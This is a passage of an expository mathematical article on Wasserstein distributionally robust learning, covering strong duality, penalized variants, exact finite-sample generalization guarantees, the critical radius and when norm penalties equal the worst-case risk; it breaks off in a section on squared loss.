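# Regularized and unregularized Wasserstein distributionally robust learning: when a penalty can replace the worst case, and what each form guarantees

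## The worst-case objective and three kinds of penalty

Wasserstein distributionally robust learning trains a model on a limited sample. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the sample, while the robust method minimizes the largest average loss over all distributions close to the sample. Closeness is measured by the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. The method is a branch of distributionally robust optimization, which Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Early work took the worst case over all distributions with given moments. Pflug and Wozabal were the first to use Wasserstein distance instead, in a 2007 paper on choosing portfolios.

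For many models, the worst-case loss equals the ordinary training loss plus a familiar penalty, such as the norm of the weights. Researchers have also added other penalties to make the worst case easier to compute. All of these methods are called "regularized", although they penalize different things and support different claims about new data.

### Why the training loss is too optimistic

A model's loss on a data point z is f(z), so choosing a model means choosing a function f from some class. The true risk of f is its average under P, the unknown distribution that generates the data. The learner has n points z₁, …, zₙ drawn independently from P, or equivalently the empirical distribution P_n, which gives each point weight 1/n. Empirical risk minimization picks the f with the smallest average loss on those points.

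For a single f fixed in advance, the training average is an unbiased estimate of the true risk. Choosing f by its training loss introduces the bias. Suppose we toss a fair coin and have two models, one with loss 0 on heads and 1 on tails, the other the reverse. Both have true risk ½, but after one toss the smallest training loss is 0 whichever way the coin lands.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) gives the general argument in two lines. On any sample, the smallest training loss is at most the training loss of the model with the lowest true risk, so on average over samples it is at most that lowest true risk. The true risk of the chosen model is never less than the lowest achievable. On average, the chosen model's true risk is therefore at least as large as its training loss, and decision analysts call this gap the optimizer's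 curse. More data shrinks the gap but may be expensive or impossible to get, so the robust approach changes the objective instead.

### Moving mass on a line

A transport plan π between two distributions is a joint distribution of a starting point z and an end point z′. Kuhn and colleagues, in the 2024 survey, picture two piles of sand and a set of instructions for reshaping one into the other: for each origin, the plan fixes what share of the sand there goes to each destination. With d(z, z′) for the distance between two points and an exponent p ≥ 1, the Wasserstein distance is

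W_p(P_n, Q) = ( inf over plans π from P_n to Q of E_π[ d(z, z′)^p ] )^(1/p).

Suppose the sample is two points on a line, at 0 and 2, each with weight ½, and Q has weight ½ at 2 and ½ at 4. One plan moves both points right by 2. Another leaves the point at 2 in place and moves the point at 0 to 4. With p = 1 the plans tie, because both have average distance 2, so W₁ = 2. With p = 2 the first plan has average squared distance 4 and the second has 8, so the first is optimal and W₂ = √4 = 2. A larger p penalizes long moves more heavily relative to short ones.

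The ambiguity set of radius ρ holds every distribution Q with W_p(P_n, Q) ≤ ρ, and the robust risk of f is the largest average loss in that set:

R_ρ(f) = sup { E_Q[f] : W_p(P_n, Q) ≤ ρ }.

Training then means minimizing R_ρ(f) over the class. We can think of the worst case as the work of an adversary who sees the model and moves the data to increase its loss, within a limit on the distance. At ρ = 0 the adversary cannot move the data, and the problem is empirical risk minimization again. R_ρ(f) is called the empirical robust risk when its definition is centred on P_n, and the true robust risk when it is centred on P. Nobody can compute the true robust risk, but it is useful in proofs. In the example, let the loss be f(z) = z. With a radius of 2, the adversary can raise the mean by at most 2, from 1 to 3, so the robust risk is 3.

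*Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) points out a defect of balls built on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ that compares their densities. Every distribution in such a ball around P_n must put positive mass on each training point. If P has a density, it puts no mass on any single point, so the ball does not contain P however large the sample. A Wasserstein ball around P_n also contains continuous distributions, and with a large enough radius it contains P with high probability.

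### From all distributions to one number

The supremum in the robust risk runs over an infinite-dimensional set. Strong duality removes that difficulty. For ρ > 0 and under mild conditions,

R_ρ(f) = inf over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ^p + (1/n) Σᵢ sup over z′ of [ f(z′) − λ d(zᵢ, z′)^p ] }.

The dual multiplier λ is a penalty per unit of transport cost. A transport plan from P_n specifies where to move the mass at each of the n training points, and only the limit on total cost links these choices. Replacing the limit with the penalty removes that link, so we can choose each point's destination separately, by maximizing the loss minus λ times the transport cost. We then need to find the right value of λ.

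One half of the proof shows that every λ ≥ 0 gives an upper bound on the robust risk. Take any Q within the radius and a transport plan that makes the average of d(z, z′)^p minimal, or as close to minimal as desired. The average of f under Q equals the average of f(z′) − λd(z, z′)^p under the plan, plus λ times the average of d(z, z′)^p. The first part is at most the average of the suprema, and the second is at most λρ^p.

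For the other half, Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, treat the robust risk as a function of the transport budget ρ^p. Mixing two plans half and half averages both their transport costs and their losses, so this function is concave, and at every positive budget a concave function equals the lowest of the straight lines that lie on or above it. Each λ gives one such line, with slope λ and the average of the suprema as its intercept. The best λ is the slope of the line that touches the curve at the chosen budget. It is the rate at which the robust risk rises with the budget, and it never increases as the radius grows. When it reaches zero, the robust risk has reached the largest value the loss can take, and a larger budget no longer raises it.

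In the example, with f(z) = z and p = 2, each point moves right by 1/(2λ) and gains 1/(4λ) after subtracting λ times the squared distance moved. The dual objective at radius 2 is 4λ + 1 + 1/(4λ), which is smallest at λ = ¼, where it equals 3 as before. Raising the budget, which is the squared radius, from 4 to 5 increases the robust risk by about 0.236. This is slightly less than the 0.25 predicted by the slope at 4, because the robust risk is concave in the budget.

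Earlier proofs of the formula needed more advanced tools or more restrictive assumptions. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, and separately Zhao and Guan, treated p = 1 with a discrete centre. Gao and Kleywegt, in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016), covered every p ≥ 1 by constructing near-worst distributions directly. Zhang and colleagues need only a measurability condition, which lets one take the supremum point by point inside the average. They show that the formula holds for all positive radii if and only if the condition does.

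The dual formula can fail at radius zero. In one example, all the data are at 0, and the loss is 0 there and 1 everywhere else. With no transport allowed, the risk is 0, but any positive radius lets the adversary move all the mass off the origin and raise the risk to 1. The dual formula is continuous in the radius, so it cannot match this jump and differs from the robust risk at zero. This cannot happen if the loss is continuous and does not grow too fast.

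### What the radius bounds

From here on, ρ bounds the distance W_p itself, as in the 2019 tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues. Two papers whose guarantees matter later use ρ differently. One, *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023), takes p = 2 and bounds half the squared distance by the square of its radius. A radius of r in that paper therefore allows W_2 to be as large as √2·r, and the paper's multiplier is twice the λ used here.

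In *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, Le and Malick (2024) bound the transport cost itself by their radius. When the cost is the p-th power of a distance, their radius r corresponds to a distance of r^(1/p). The two are equal when p = 1, but the difference can mislead when p = 2, because both papers require a radius of order 1/√n. With 10,000 training points, and ignoring constants, that radius is a distance of about 0.01 for Azizian and colleagues and, with squared distance as the cost, about 0.1 for Le and Malick.

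### A penalty on the model, on transport, or on the plan

A model penalty does away with the adversary. The learner minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ f(zᵢ) + ρ·J(f),

where J(f) depends on the model, for instance through the norm of its weights or the size of the loss gradient at the data. One natural choice is the Lipschitz constant of f, the steepest slope between any two points. For p = 1, as the 2024 survey by Kuhn and colleagues explains, the training loss plus ρ times this constant is never less than the robust risk, and for many linear prediction models it is equal to it. Where equality fails, a penalty may still be close when the radius is small. *Scenario-based Regularization* (2025) builds on an expansion of this sort, in which the first-order effect of a small radius is a charge for the loss's sensitivity to changes in the data.

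A transport price keeps the adversary but removes the limit. The learner fixes λ before training and minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ sup over z′ of [ f(z′) − λ d(zᵢ, z′)^p ].

This is the dual formula without the search over λ or the term λρ^p. Zhang and colleagues call it the soft-penalty counterpart of the radius problem, and Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi made it the basis of a training method. When λ is fixed instead of the radius, how far the adversary moves the data depends on the model. For example, let the loss be f(z) = az with p = 2. With a fixed radius, the adversary moves the data by ρ whatever the slope, which adds |a|ρ to the average loss. With a fixed λ, it moves the data by |a|/(2λ), which adds a²/(4λ). A single λ therefore corresponds to a larger radius for steeper models.

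An entropy penalty keeps both the adversary and the radius, and discourages the adversary from using sharply concentrated plans. The learner minimizes

sup over π of { E_π[f(z′)] − ε KL(π | π₀) },

where π ranges over plans that start from P_n and satisfy E_π[d(z, z′)^p] ≤ ρ^p. The term KL(π | π₀) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the plan from a fixed reference plan π₀, and ε sets its strength. A common reference adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each training point. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2022), in *Regularization for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also allow the divergence in the constraint, which then reads E_π[d(z, z′)^p] + τ KL(π | π₀) ≤ ρ^p.

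The entropy penalty mainly makes computation easier. In the dual, it replaces the hard search for the worst z′ with a smooth average over random perturbations. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (Villuendas, Besançon and Malick, 2026) relies on this smoothing to estimate gradients from random draws. When a fixed transport penalty replaces the radius, setting ε to zero leaves only that penalty, and *Gradient Flow Sampler-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) recovers the method of Sinha and colleagues in this way.

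The learner has to choose the reference plan π₀. Entropy penalties are standard in computing ordinary transport distances, where both end distributions are known and their product serves as the reference. Here the adversary chooses the second distribution, so that reference is not available, as Azizian and colleagues note in the 2022 paper. The choice of π₀ restricts the adversary, because the divergence is infinite for any plan that puts mass where π₀ has none. With Gaussian noise as the reference, this excludes the plan that leaves every training point where it is, so any plan with a finite penalty has to blur the data at least a little.

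The three changes also differ in whether they overstate or understate the robust risk. The Lipschitz-penalized objective is never below the robust risk. The entropic objective never exceeds it at the same radius, because a Kullback-Leibler divergence between distributions is never negative and subtracting it can only lower the adversary's maximum. The objective with the transport penalty gives an upper bound once λρ^p is added, but without that term it can be below the robust risk. In the example with f(z) = z and λ = ¼, it equals 2, while the robust risk at radius 2 is 3.

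### Two meanings of "regularization"

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn write that taking the worst case "regularizes the optimization problem". They mean that robustness itself acts like a penalty on the learner and reduces the optimizer's curse. Azizian and colleagues (2022) use the same word for a term they add to the robust problem, and they warn in a footnote against confusing the two. A theorem about one kind of regularization does not automatically apply to the other. A norm penalty that reproduces the worst case is regularization in the first sense, and an entropy penalty is regularization in the second. A penalty on transport cost also fits the second sense, because the general framework of Azizian and colleagues allows the transport cost itself as the added term, alongside a radius.

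Two questions therefore apply to each form. The first is whether the penalized objective equals the robust risk or approximates it, and with what error. The second is whether the objective is an upper bound on the true risk, with high probability and for every model in the class. An objective far above the robust risk may bound the true risk despite being a poor approximation, while one that approaches the robust risk from below can be a good approximation and still fail to bound the true risk.

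## What the worst-case objective guarantees without a penalty

We can compute the empirical robust risk R_ρ(f), but not the true risk. Under an exact guarantee, with high probability over the sample, R_ρ(f) is at least the true risk of f for every model in the class at once, with no error term. The guarantee therefore also covers the model we train on that sample. The hard part is finding how large the radius must be for this to hold. The earliest answer was far too large for high-dimensional data, and most of the later theory is about reducing it.

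### A ball that contains P

The first argument is that if W_p(P_n, P) ≤ ρ, then P belongs to the ambiguity set, so the largest average loss over the set is at least the average under P. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn turned this into a finite-sample guarantee with concentration results, which bound the probability that P_n lies far from P. The argument requires almost no assumptions about the losses, which can be discontinuous and belong to an arbitrarily rich class.

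The drawback is that the radius can shrink very slowly as data is added. Fournier and Guillin proved in 2015 that, under mild conditions on P, a radius of order n^(-1/d) is enough when the dimension d of the data exceeds 2p. For n = 10,000 and d = 10, ignoring constants, this is about 0.40, while n^(-1/2) is 0.01. At d = 10, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data, and reducing it to 0.01 would take 10^20 points, an instance of the curse of dimensionality. Rui Gao's *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) points out that too large a radius makes the solution overly conservative, a standard complaint against robust optimization.

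A sharper analysis of the same argument would not help. Suppose P is uniform on the ten-dimensional unit cube and there are 10,000 training points. Turning P_n into P means moving mass from the training points to every part of the cube, so W₁(P_n, P) is at least the average distance from a random point of the cube to its nearest training point. Balls of radius r around the training points have a total volume of at most 10,000 × 2.55 × r^10, which stays below 1 until r reaches 0.36. Most of the cube is therefore almost that far from every training point, and the average distance is at least about 0.33 wherever the points fall. A Wasserstein ball around P_n needs at least that radius to contain P. The 2019 tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues gives the general result that the slow rate is essentially optimal for a ball that has to contain P.

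### Why P can lie outside the ball

The guarantee concerns only the average losses of the models in the class, and these can be close under P_n and P even when the two distributions are far apart. For example, if the losses on the same cube are f(z) = ⟨a, z⟩, for every vector a, and the adversary can move points anywhere in space, then the robust risk is the training loss plus |a|ρ, as with a linear loss on a line. The true risk exceeds the training loss by at most |a| times the distance between the mean of P and the mean of the sample, so the guarantee holds for all a at once as soon as ρ is at least that distance. With 10,000 points the distance is typically about 0.009, less than a thirtieth of the radius of any ball that contains P.

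Some classes do need the large ball. One example is the class of all functions with slope at most 1, which includes the distance from z to the nearest training point. This function has zero training loss, but its true risk in the cube is at least about 0.33. With p = 1, an adversary of radius ρ can raise its average loss by at most ρ, so the guarantee fails for this class at every radius below 0.33. The function memorizes the sample, which a model with a modest number of parameters cannot do for every sample. Getting a faster rate therefore requires restricting the class.

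Kuhn and colleagues already noted that the guarantee can hold with a much smaller radius. For p = 1, a distribution P with a density, and losses that depend smoothly on their parameters, they report that a radius of order √(log d / n) is enough. That is about 0.015 in the running example, again ignoring constants.

### The step to 1/√n

*Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances*, by Jaeho Lee and Maxim Raginsky (2017), gave one of the first analyses for general classes of models. It holds the radius fixed, and according to Azizian and colleagues (2023) its guarantees become degenerate as the radius goes to zero. The guarantees therefore do not show how quickly the radius may shrink as data accumulate.

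Blanchet, Murthy and Si found that a radius of order 1/√n is enough when the sample size n grows without limit and the dimension stays fixed. Gao calls this the first rule for choosing the radius that avoids the curse of dimensionality. However, it is a limit theorem and does not give a guarantee at any particular n. In the finite-sample results that followed, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues had an exact bound for linear models only, while Gao, and then An and Gao, covered broader classes with added error terms.

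In 2023 Azizian and colleagues proved an exact guarantee at the 1/√n rate, for finite samples and for general classes, including nonlinear models. They study the robust objective as a whole, and do not first ask how far P_n is from P. Their setting is p = 2 with Euclidean distance, and they assume the following:

- The data lie in a compact convex set, and P stays a positive distance away from its edge.
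- The losses are twice differentiable. A single set of bounds covers the losses and their derivatives across the class, including how fast the derivatives change.
- The average squared gradient, E_P‖∇f‖², stays above some positive number throughout the class.
- The losses behave regularly near their maxima. Away from its maximizers, each loss stays below its maximum by a margin common to the class, and close to them it falls off at least quadratically.

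Under these conditions there is a ρ_n of order √((1 + log(1/δ))/n) such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_ρ(f) ≥ E_Q[f] for every f in the class and every Q with W₂(P, Q)² ≤ ρ(ρ − ρ_n).

Setting Q = P gives the exact guarantee. The radius must be at least of order 1/√n and at most about half the critical radius ρ_c, a constant that depends on P and the class. A second theorem drops the condition on the maxima but also requires the radius to stay below another positive constant, which has no simple interpretation.

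The second theorem covers most smooth parametric models with a compact set of parameters. The main condition is that no parameter value makes the gradient with respect to the data vanish almost everywhere. Neural networks with smooth activation functions such as the hyperbolic tangent qualify, but networks with the ReLU activation, max(0, x), do not, because it is not differentiable at zero. For the first theorem, Azizian and colleagues verify the condition on the maxima for linear and logistic regression when the parameter set excludes the origin.

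Le and Malick dispense with smoothness altogether. They need a compact space of data, a continuous transport cost that is zero only when nothing moves, and a compact class of continuous losses with finite Dudley entropy. That entropy is

∫₀^∞ √(log N(t)) dt,

where N(t) is the largest number of losses in the class that all differ from one another by at least t somewhere. For losses that are Lipschitz in the data and in k bounded parameters, the entropy is finite and grows like √k. For the class of all functions with slope at most 1 it is infinite in two or more dimensions, so the memorizing function above falls outside the theorem. ReLU networks, support vector machines, k-means clustering and data with categorical features all fall inside it. Le and Malick also show that the margin condition of Azizian and colleagues amounts to requiring the maximizers to vary continuously with the loss.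 A loss with two peaks breaks this requirement if the peaks swap rank as a parameter changes.

Their limit on the transport cost is r, which equals ρ^p when the cost is the p-th power of a distance, and r_c is the critical radius measured as a cost. If r_c > 0, n > 16(α + β)²/r_c², and r > α/√n, then with probability at least 1 − δ the robust risk is at least the true risk for every model in the class. The constants α and β depend on the size of the losses, the entropy, δ, and a lower bound on the dual multiplier.

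Le and Malick also bound the robust risk from above. If every loss has Lipschitz constant at most L, and r is at most r_c/4 − α/√n, then with probability at least 1 − δ

R_ρ(f) ≤ E_P[f] + L(r + α/√n)^(1/p).

This second inequality matters as much as the first, because a very large radius is enough to give an upper bound on the true risk. For p = 1 and the smallest permitted r, the robust risk exceeds the true risk by at most O(1/√n).

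### How sampling error uses up the radius

Both papers prove their guarantees in the same way, through the dual formula, whose inner supremum we write as

φ_λ(z) = sup over z′ of [ f(z′) − λ d(z, z′)^p ].

The empirical robust risk is the lowest value over λ of λρ^p + E_{P_n}[φ_λ], and the true robust risk is the same with P in place of P_n.

Suppose that for every model in the class the best λ is at least some λ_low > 0. Let G be the largest value, over all models and all λ ≥ λ_low, of

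(E_P[φ_λ] − E_{P_n}[φ_λ]) / λ.

By the definition of G, every λ ≥ λ_low satisfies

λρ^p + E_{P_n}[φ_λ] ≥ λ(ρ^p − G) + E_P[φ_λ].

Minimizing both sides over λ turns the left side into the empirical robust risk. The right side is then at least the true robust risk with the transport budget reduced from ρ^p to ρ^p − G. As long as that reduced budget is nonnegative, the true robust risk is at least the true risk, because the adversary can always leave P unchanged.

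Dividing by λ makes the guarantee exact because it turns the sampling error into a multiple of λ, which merges with the term λρ^p. The error then reduces the budget instead of remaining a separate term. Swapping P and P_n gives a bound in the other direction. Azizian and colleagues use this to show that the empirical robust risk lies between two true robust risks, with squared radii ρ(ρ − ρ_n) and ρ(ρ + ρ_n).

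We still have to bound G. The ratio φ_λ/λ equals the supremum over z′ of f(z′)/λ − d(z, z′)^p. If we change f by at most t everywhere, φ_λ also changes by at most t, so maximizing over z′ does not make the class any richer. The only new parameter is 1/λ, which ranges over a bounded interval. Standard concentration results then show that G is of order 1/√n, with a constant that grows as λ_low shrinks. The bound does not depend separately on the dimension of the data, because no step bounds the distance between the distributions P_n and P. The dimension can still affect the bound through the number of parameters.

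The lower bound on λ is the difficult part. If this multiplier is close to zero, increasing the radius adds almost nothing to the robust risk, so no reasonable radius can make up for the sampling error.

For small radii, Azizian and colleagues approximate φ_λ(z) by f(z) + ‖∇f(z)‖²/(4λ). With this approximation the best multiplier is

λ = √(E_P‖∇f‖²) / (2ρ),

so the condition on the gradient keeps it away from zero. For radii near the critical one the approximation is no longer good enough, and there the first theorem uses the condition on the maxima.

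Le and Malick consider the smallest budget, over the class, that the adversary would use at a given λ. This amount equals the critical cost r_c at λ = 0 and falls as λ rises. Using the compactness of the class, they prove that it does not drop abruptly near λ = 0, so it stays at or above r_c/4 for all λ up to some 2λ_low. If the actual budget is below r_c/4, the optimal multiplier must therefore exceed 2λ_low. To extend this result from P to the sample, they check that the dual objective slopes downward between λ_low and 2λ_low. Because the objective is convex, its minimum then lies at λ_low or above.

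### Two rates for squared distance

For squared distance, the two papers' 1/√n rates correspond to different distance radii because λ_low behaves differently in their proofs. In the analysis of Azizian and colleagues, λ_low grows like 1/ρ as the radius shrinks, so G is of order ρ/√n and the requirement ρ² > G gives a radius of order n^(-1/2). In Le and Malick's analysis, λ_low is a fixed constant and G is of order 1/√n whatever the radius. Then ρ² must exceed a multiple of 1/√n, which gives a distance radius of order n^(-1/4). This radius shrinks more slowly but still avoids the curse of dimensionality, and the excess over the true risk is of the same order.

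The slower rate is unavoidable under Le and Malick's assumptions. Suppose the data take only the values −1 and 1, with equal probability, and the loss is 0 at −1 and 1 at 1. Moving a share m of the mass from −1 to 1 gives a squared Wasserstein distance of 4m, so an adversary with radius ρ can raise the average loss by ρ²/4. The true risk is ½. The training loss is the share of the sample at 1, which has a standard deviation of 0.005 with 10,000 points. For the robust risk to reach ½ on 95% of samples, ρ²/4 must be at least about 0.008, so the radius must be at least about 0.18. A radius of 0.01 adds only 0.000025 to the training loss, and the guarantee then fails on almost half of all samples.

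This example meets all of Le and Malick's assumptions, yet its multiplier is ¼ at every small radius instead of growing like 1/ρ. The same happens on the whole line if the loss is smooth and flat at both data points, because a small move then raises the loss by an amount proportional to the square of the move's length. The adversary's gain is therefore of order ρ². At a radius of order 1/√n, that gain is of order 1/n, which is too small to cover a sampling error of order 1/√n. The faster rate depends on the gradient condition of Azizian and colleagues, which excludes this case.

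### The critical radius

A radius can also be too large. Once the adversary can afford to move all the mass to points where the loss is highest, the robust risk equals the maximum of the loss and no longer depends on the data. The critical radius is where this first happens for some model in the class:

ρ_c^p = inf over f of E_P[ (distance from z to the nearest maximizer of f)^p ].

Let the data space be [−1, 1], let P be uniform on [−½, ½], and let f(z) = z, which is maximized only at z = 1. With squared distance as the transport cost, moving every point to 1 takes an average of (1 − z)², or 1 + 1/12 ≈ 1.083. The critical radius is the square root of this, about 1.04. Up to a radius of ½, the adversary shifts every point to the right by ρ, and the true robust risk equals ρ. Beyond ½, points begin to hit the boundary. From the critical radius on, the robust risk stays at 1.

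The first theorem of Azizian and colleagues applies up to about half the critical radius, here 0.52. Le and Malick's guarantee has no upper limit on the radius, because the robust risk never falls as the radius grows. But they show that for radii somewhat above the critical one, with high probability, the empirical robust risk of some model equals the maximum of its loss, which makes the guarantee useless for that model, though still true.

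The critical radius depends on which data the adversary may use. If we widen the space in the example to [−10, 10] without changing P or f, the critical radius rises from 1.04 to about 10. Declaring a wider range of possible data therefore permits larger radii, but the adversary is more powerful at those radii.

Both sets of theorems need a positive critical radius, which rules out losses that are constant on the data. Le and Malick show that when P can produce every point of the space, the critical radius is positive if and only if the class contains no constant loss. They argue that this is a mild restriction, since a model that predicts the whole population without error is unrealistic. The condition is stronger than the guarantee requires. For example, the class of losses f(z) = az with slopes a from 0 to 1 includes a = 0, which makes the critical radius zero, so the theorems do not apply.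 But at small radii the robust risk is a(sample mean + ρ) and the true risk is a times the mean of P, so the guarantee holds for every slope with a single radius larger than the error in the sample mean. The proof fails for this class because the best multiplier, a/(2ρ), can be arbitrarily close to zero.

### Data that change after training

The result of Azizian and colleagues bounds the average loss under P and also under every distribution Q with W₂(P, Q)² ≤ ρ(ρ − ρ_n), so it still applies when the data in use differ somewhat from the training data. Suppose the sampling error requires ρ_n = 0.02 and the user sets ρ = 0.1. The bound then covers shifts of up to √(0.1 × 0.08) ≈ 0.089. This allows every data point to move by 0.089, or about 0.8% of the points to move by 1. Moving 5% of the points by 1 would be too large a shift, since that is a W₂ distance of 0.22.

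The containment argument also covers shifts, but only up to the part of the radius left over after the ball reaches P. In the ten-dimensional cube, a radius of 0.4 leaves at most 0.07 for shifts. In Le and Malick's version, α/√n of the transport budget covers sampling error and the rest covers shifts.

More data reduces sampling error but does not prevent shifts in the data distribution, so a user who expects such shifts has reason to keep the radius fixed as n grows. Both exact guarantees permit a fixed radius. The error terms in the bounds by Gao and by An and Gao vanish only when the radius goes to zero, so those bounds suit a user worried only about sampling error.

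### Would a constant added to the training loss do as well?

A sceptic could say that exactness is a matter of bookkeeping. The concentration result behind both proofs also applies directly to the losses. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the class satisfies

E_P[f] ≤ training loss + (48 × entropy)/√n + B√(2 log(1/δ)/n),

where B is the width of the range of the losses. If we move the last two terms into the objective, then "training loss plus a constant over √n" is an upper bound on the true risk with no error term either. Le and Malick describe exact bounds as out of reach for ordinary training, but on this view ordinary training misses them only because nobody adds the constant to its objective.

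The added constant is the same for every model, so minimizing with it gives the same model as ordinary training. The robust objective instead adds an amount that depends on how much each model's loss can rise when the data move. For example, if one linear loss has training loss 0.30 and slope 2, and another has training loss 0.31 and slope 0.5, adding a constant leaves the first lower. At a radius of 0.02, however, their robust risks are 0.34 and 0.32, so minimizing the robust objective selects the second. The constant also gives no protection if the data shift after training.

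The sceptic's case holds up well for someone who only wants a certificate of the true risk on unchanged data. Neither paper shows that its bound is tighter than the training loss plus a constant, and the constants in the theorems are very large. For the single loss f(z) = z above, with squared distance and δ = 0.05, λ_low can be about 0.48, which makes α about 628. Le and Malick's theorem then requires roughly 5.8 million data points and, with that many, a distance radius of at least 0.51. At that sample size, the constant in the sceptic's bound would be about 0.002. A radius of about 0.0002 suffices on 95% of samples, because it only has to cover the error in the sample mean. The explicit version of the small-radius step in Azizian and colleagues' proof also has a large constant, a numerical factor of 8,192 in the lower limit on the radius.

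We could do this calculation only because we knew P. In practice the critical radius and λ_low depend on the unknown distribution, whereas the sceptic's constant depends only on the entropy and the range of the losses. Le and Malick can estimate the two quantities for some models. In linear regression with squared Euclidean cost and data in a ball of known size, λ_low can be at least ½. In logistic regression their estimate shrinks exponentially as the product of the data's diameter and the largest squared weight norm grows, and α grows accordingly. They suggest that sharper constants could come from using the structure of particular models, or the fact that training reaches only a small part of the class.

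The theorems give the rate at which the required radius shrinks with more data, but not its starting value. With four times as much data, the radius needed against sampling error halves if the gradient condition holds, and falls by a factor of √2 under the weaker assumptions with squared distance. Both papers leave the choice of radius as an open problem, so users tend to tune it on data. Tuning does not by itself invalidate the guarantee. The robust risk never decreases as the radius grows, so if the bound holds at the smallest radius the theorem allows, it also holds on the same sample at every larger radius, including one chosen after looking at the data. But tuning may well settle on a radius below that unknown threshold, where the theorems give no guarantee.

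## When a norm penalty equals the worst case exactly

For a linear loss on data that can move anywhere, the robust risk equals the training loss plus the radius times the norm of the weights. A learner can minimize that sum with ordinary software, without searching for a worst-case distribution. The same shortcut works for several standard methods, including logistic regression, support vector machines and a close relative of the lasso. Whether the penalty exactly equals the worst case depends on the shape of the loss, the exponent p and the space the data can occupy.

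### The steepest slope as an upper bound

Suppose f has Lipschitz constant L, so that f(z′) − f(z) ≤ L·d(z, z′) for every pair of points. Take any Q with W₁(P_n, Q) ≤ ρ, and a plan π that turns P_n into Q with an average distance of at most ρ + η, where η > 0 is as small as we like. Then

E_Q[f] − E_{P_n}[f] = E_π[f(z′) − f(z)] ≤ L·E_π[d(z, z′)] ≤ L(ρ + η).

Letting η go to zero and taking the supremum over Q gives

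R_ρ(f) ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ f(zᵢ) + ρL.

The bound also holds for larger p, because W₁ never exceeds W_p and so a W_p ball lies inside the W₁ ball of the same radius.

The proof uses only slopes that start at a training point. *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (Chu, Lin and Toh, 2024) therefore replaces L with L_n, the steepest average slope from any training point to any other point. L_n is never larger than L and can be finite when L is infinite. In one of the paper's examples, the loss is h(z/2) on the interval (0, 1), where h(t) = t log t + (1 − t) log(1 − t), and the only data point is at ½. L is infinite because the loss becomes infinitely steep near zero, but L_n is about 1.12.

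### How the adversary reaches the bound

The penalty equals the worst case when the adversary can raise the expected loss by L per unit of distance over the whole budget ρ, or come arbitrarily close to doing so. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017) constructs distributions that come arbitrarily close on an unbounded space. The adversary takes a share γ of the mass at one of the n training points and moves it a distance ρn/γ in the steepest direction. The moved mass is γ/n, so the average distance is ρ for any γ. As γ shrinks to zero, the distance grows without limit, and if the average slope of the loss over that distance approaches L, the increase in expected loss approaches ρL.

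The main conditions for equality are an unbounded data space and a loss that stays as steep as it ever gets, or approaches that steepness, arbitrarily far away. A convex Lipschitz loss of a linear prediction always meets the second condition, because the slope of a convex function on a line never decreases, so its steepness approaches its maximum in at least one direction.

With the hinge loss of a support vector machine, moving a small share of the mass far can raise the average loss more than moving all of it slightly. The loss is max(0, 1 − m), where the margin m is positive when the prediction has the right sign. Take one data point with margin 3, weights of norm 1 and a radius of 0.1. Moving the whole point by 0.1 leaves the margin at 2.9 and the loss at 0. Moving 1% of the mass a distance of 10 gives that share a loss of 8 and raises the average to 0.08. Moving 0.1% a distance of 100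 raises the average to 0.098. The supremum is 0.1, exactly the radius times the norm, but no distribution attains it.

A norm penalty derived from W₁ protects against tiny amounts of probability mass at distances no real data would reach. Older robust methods move each training point as a whole. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove that the two approaches agree if at least one training point sits where the loss has its steepest slope. For the hinge loss, some training point must have a margin below 1. The logistic loss never satisfies the condition because it approaches its steepest slope without reaching it.

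### When the data space is too small

Let the loss be f(z) = z on [−1, 1], with one data point at 0.9 and a W₁ radius of 0.5. The penalized objective is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. But the loss cannot exceed 1, and the adversary reaches 1 by moving the point 0.1 to the right, so the robust risk is 1 and the remaining 0.4 of the budget cannot increase it.

Chu and colleagues give a condition that takes the radius into account. For W₁, the penalty ρL_n is exact if every training point has a partner at least ρ away such that the average slope between them is as close to L_n as desired. The adversary then moves the right fraction of each point's mass to its partner. In the example, suitable partners exist for radii up to 0.1, and the penalty is exact over that range.

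The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If we add a second data point at −0.5, the point at 0.9 still has no partner at distance 0.5, but the adversary can use the entire budget to move the new point to 0.5. This raises the average loss from 0.2 to 0.7, an increase equal to the penalty. Equality holds up to a radius of 0.8, at which both points are at 1.

An unbounded space does not guarantee equality either. Chu and colleagues consider the loss (z + 1)/2, clipped to [0, 1], on the real line. Its Lipschitz constant is ½. With a single data point at 0, the penalty is exact up to a radius of 1, after which the robust risk stays at 1. With a single data point at −3, the loss stays at 0 until z passes −1, so the steepest average slope from the data point is ¼. At radius 1, the worst case moves a quarter of the mass to z = 1, which gives a robust risk of 0.25. A penalty based on the global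 Lipschitz constant would give 0.5. The exact penalty depends on the data as well as the model, so we cannot calculate it from the weights alone.

### Squared loss and the square-root lasso

Squared loss has no finite Lipschitz constant on an unbounded space. Under W₁, moving a fraction γ of the probability mass a distance ρ/γ can raise the average loss by an amount of order ρ²/γ, which grows without bound as γ shrinks. W₂ weights each move by its squared distance, which grows as fast as the loss, so the robust risk is finite.

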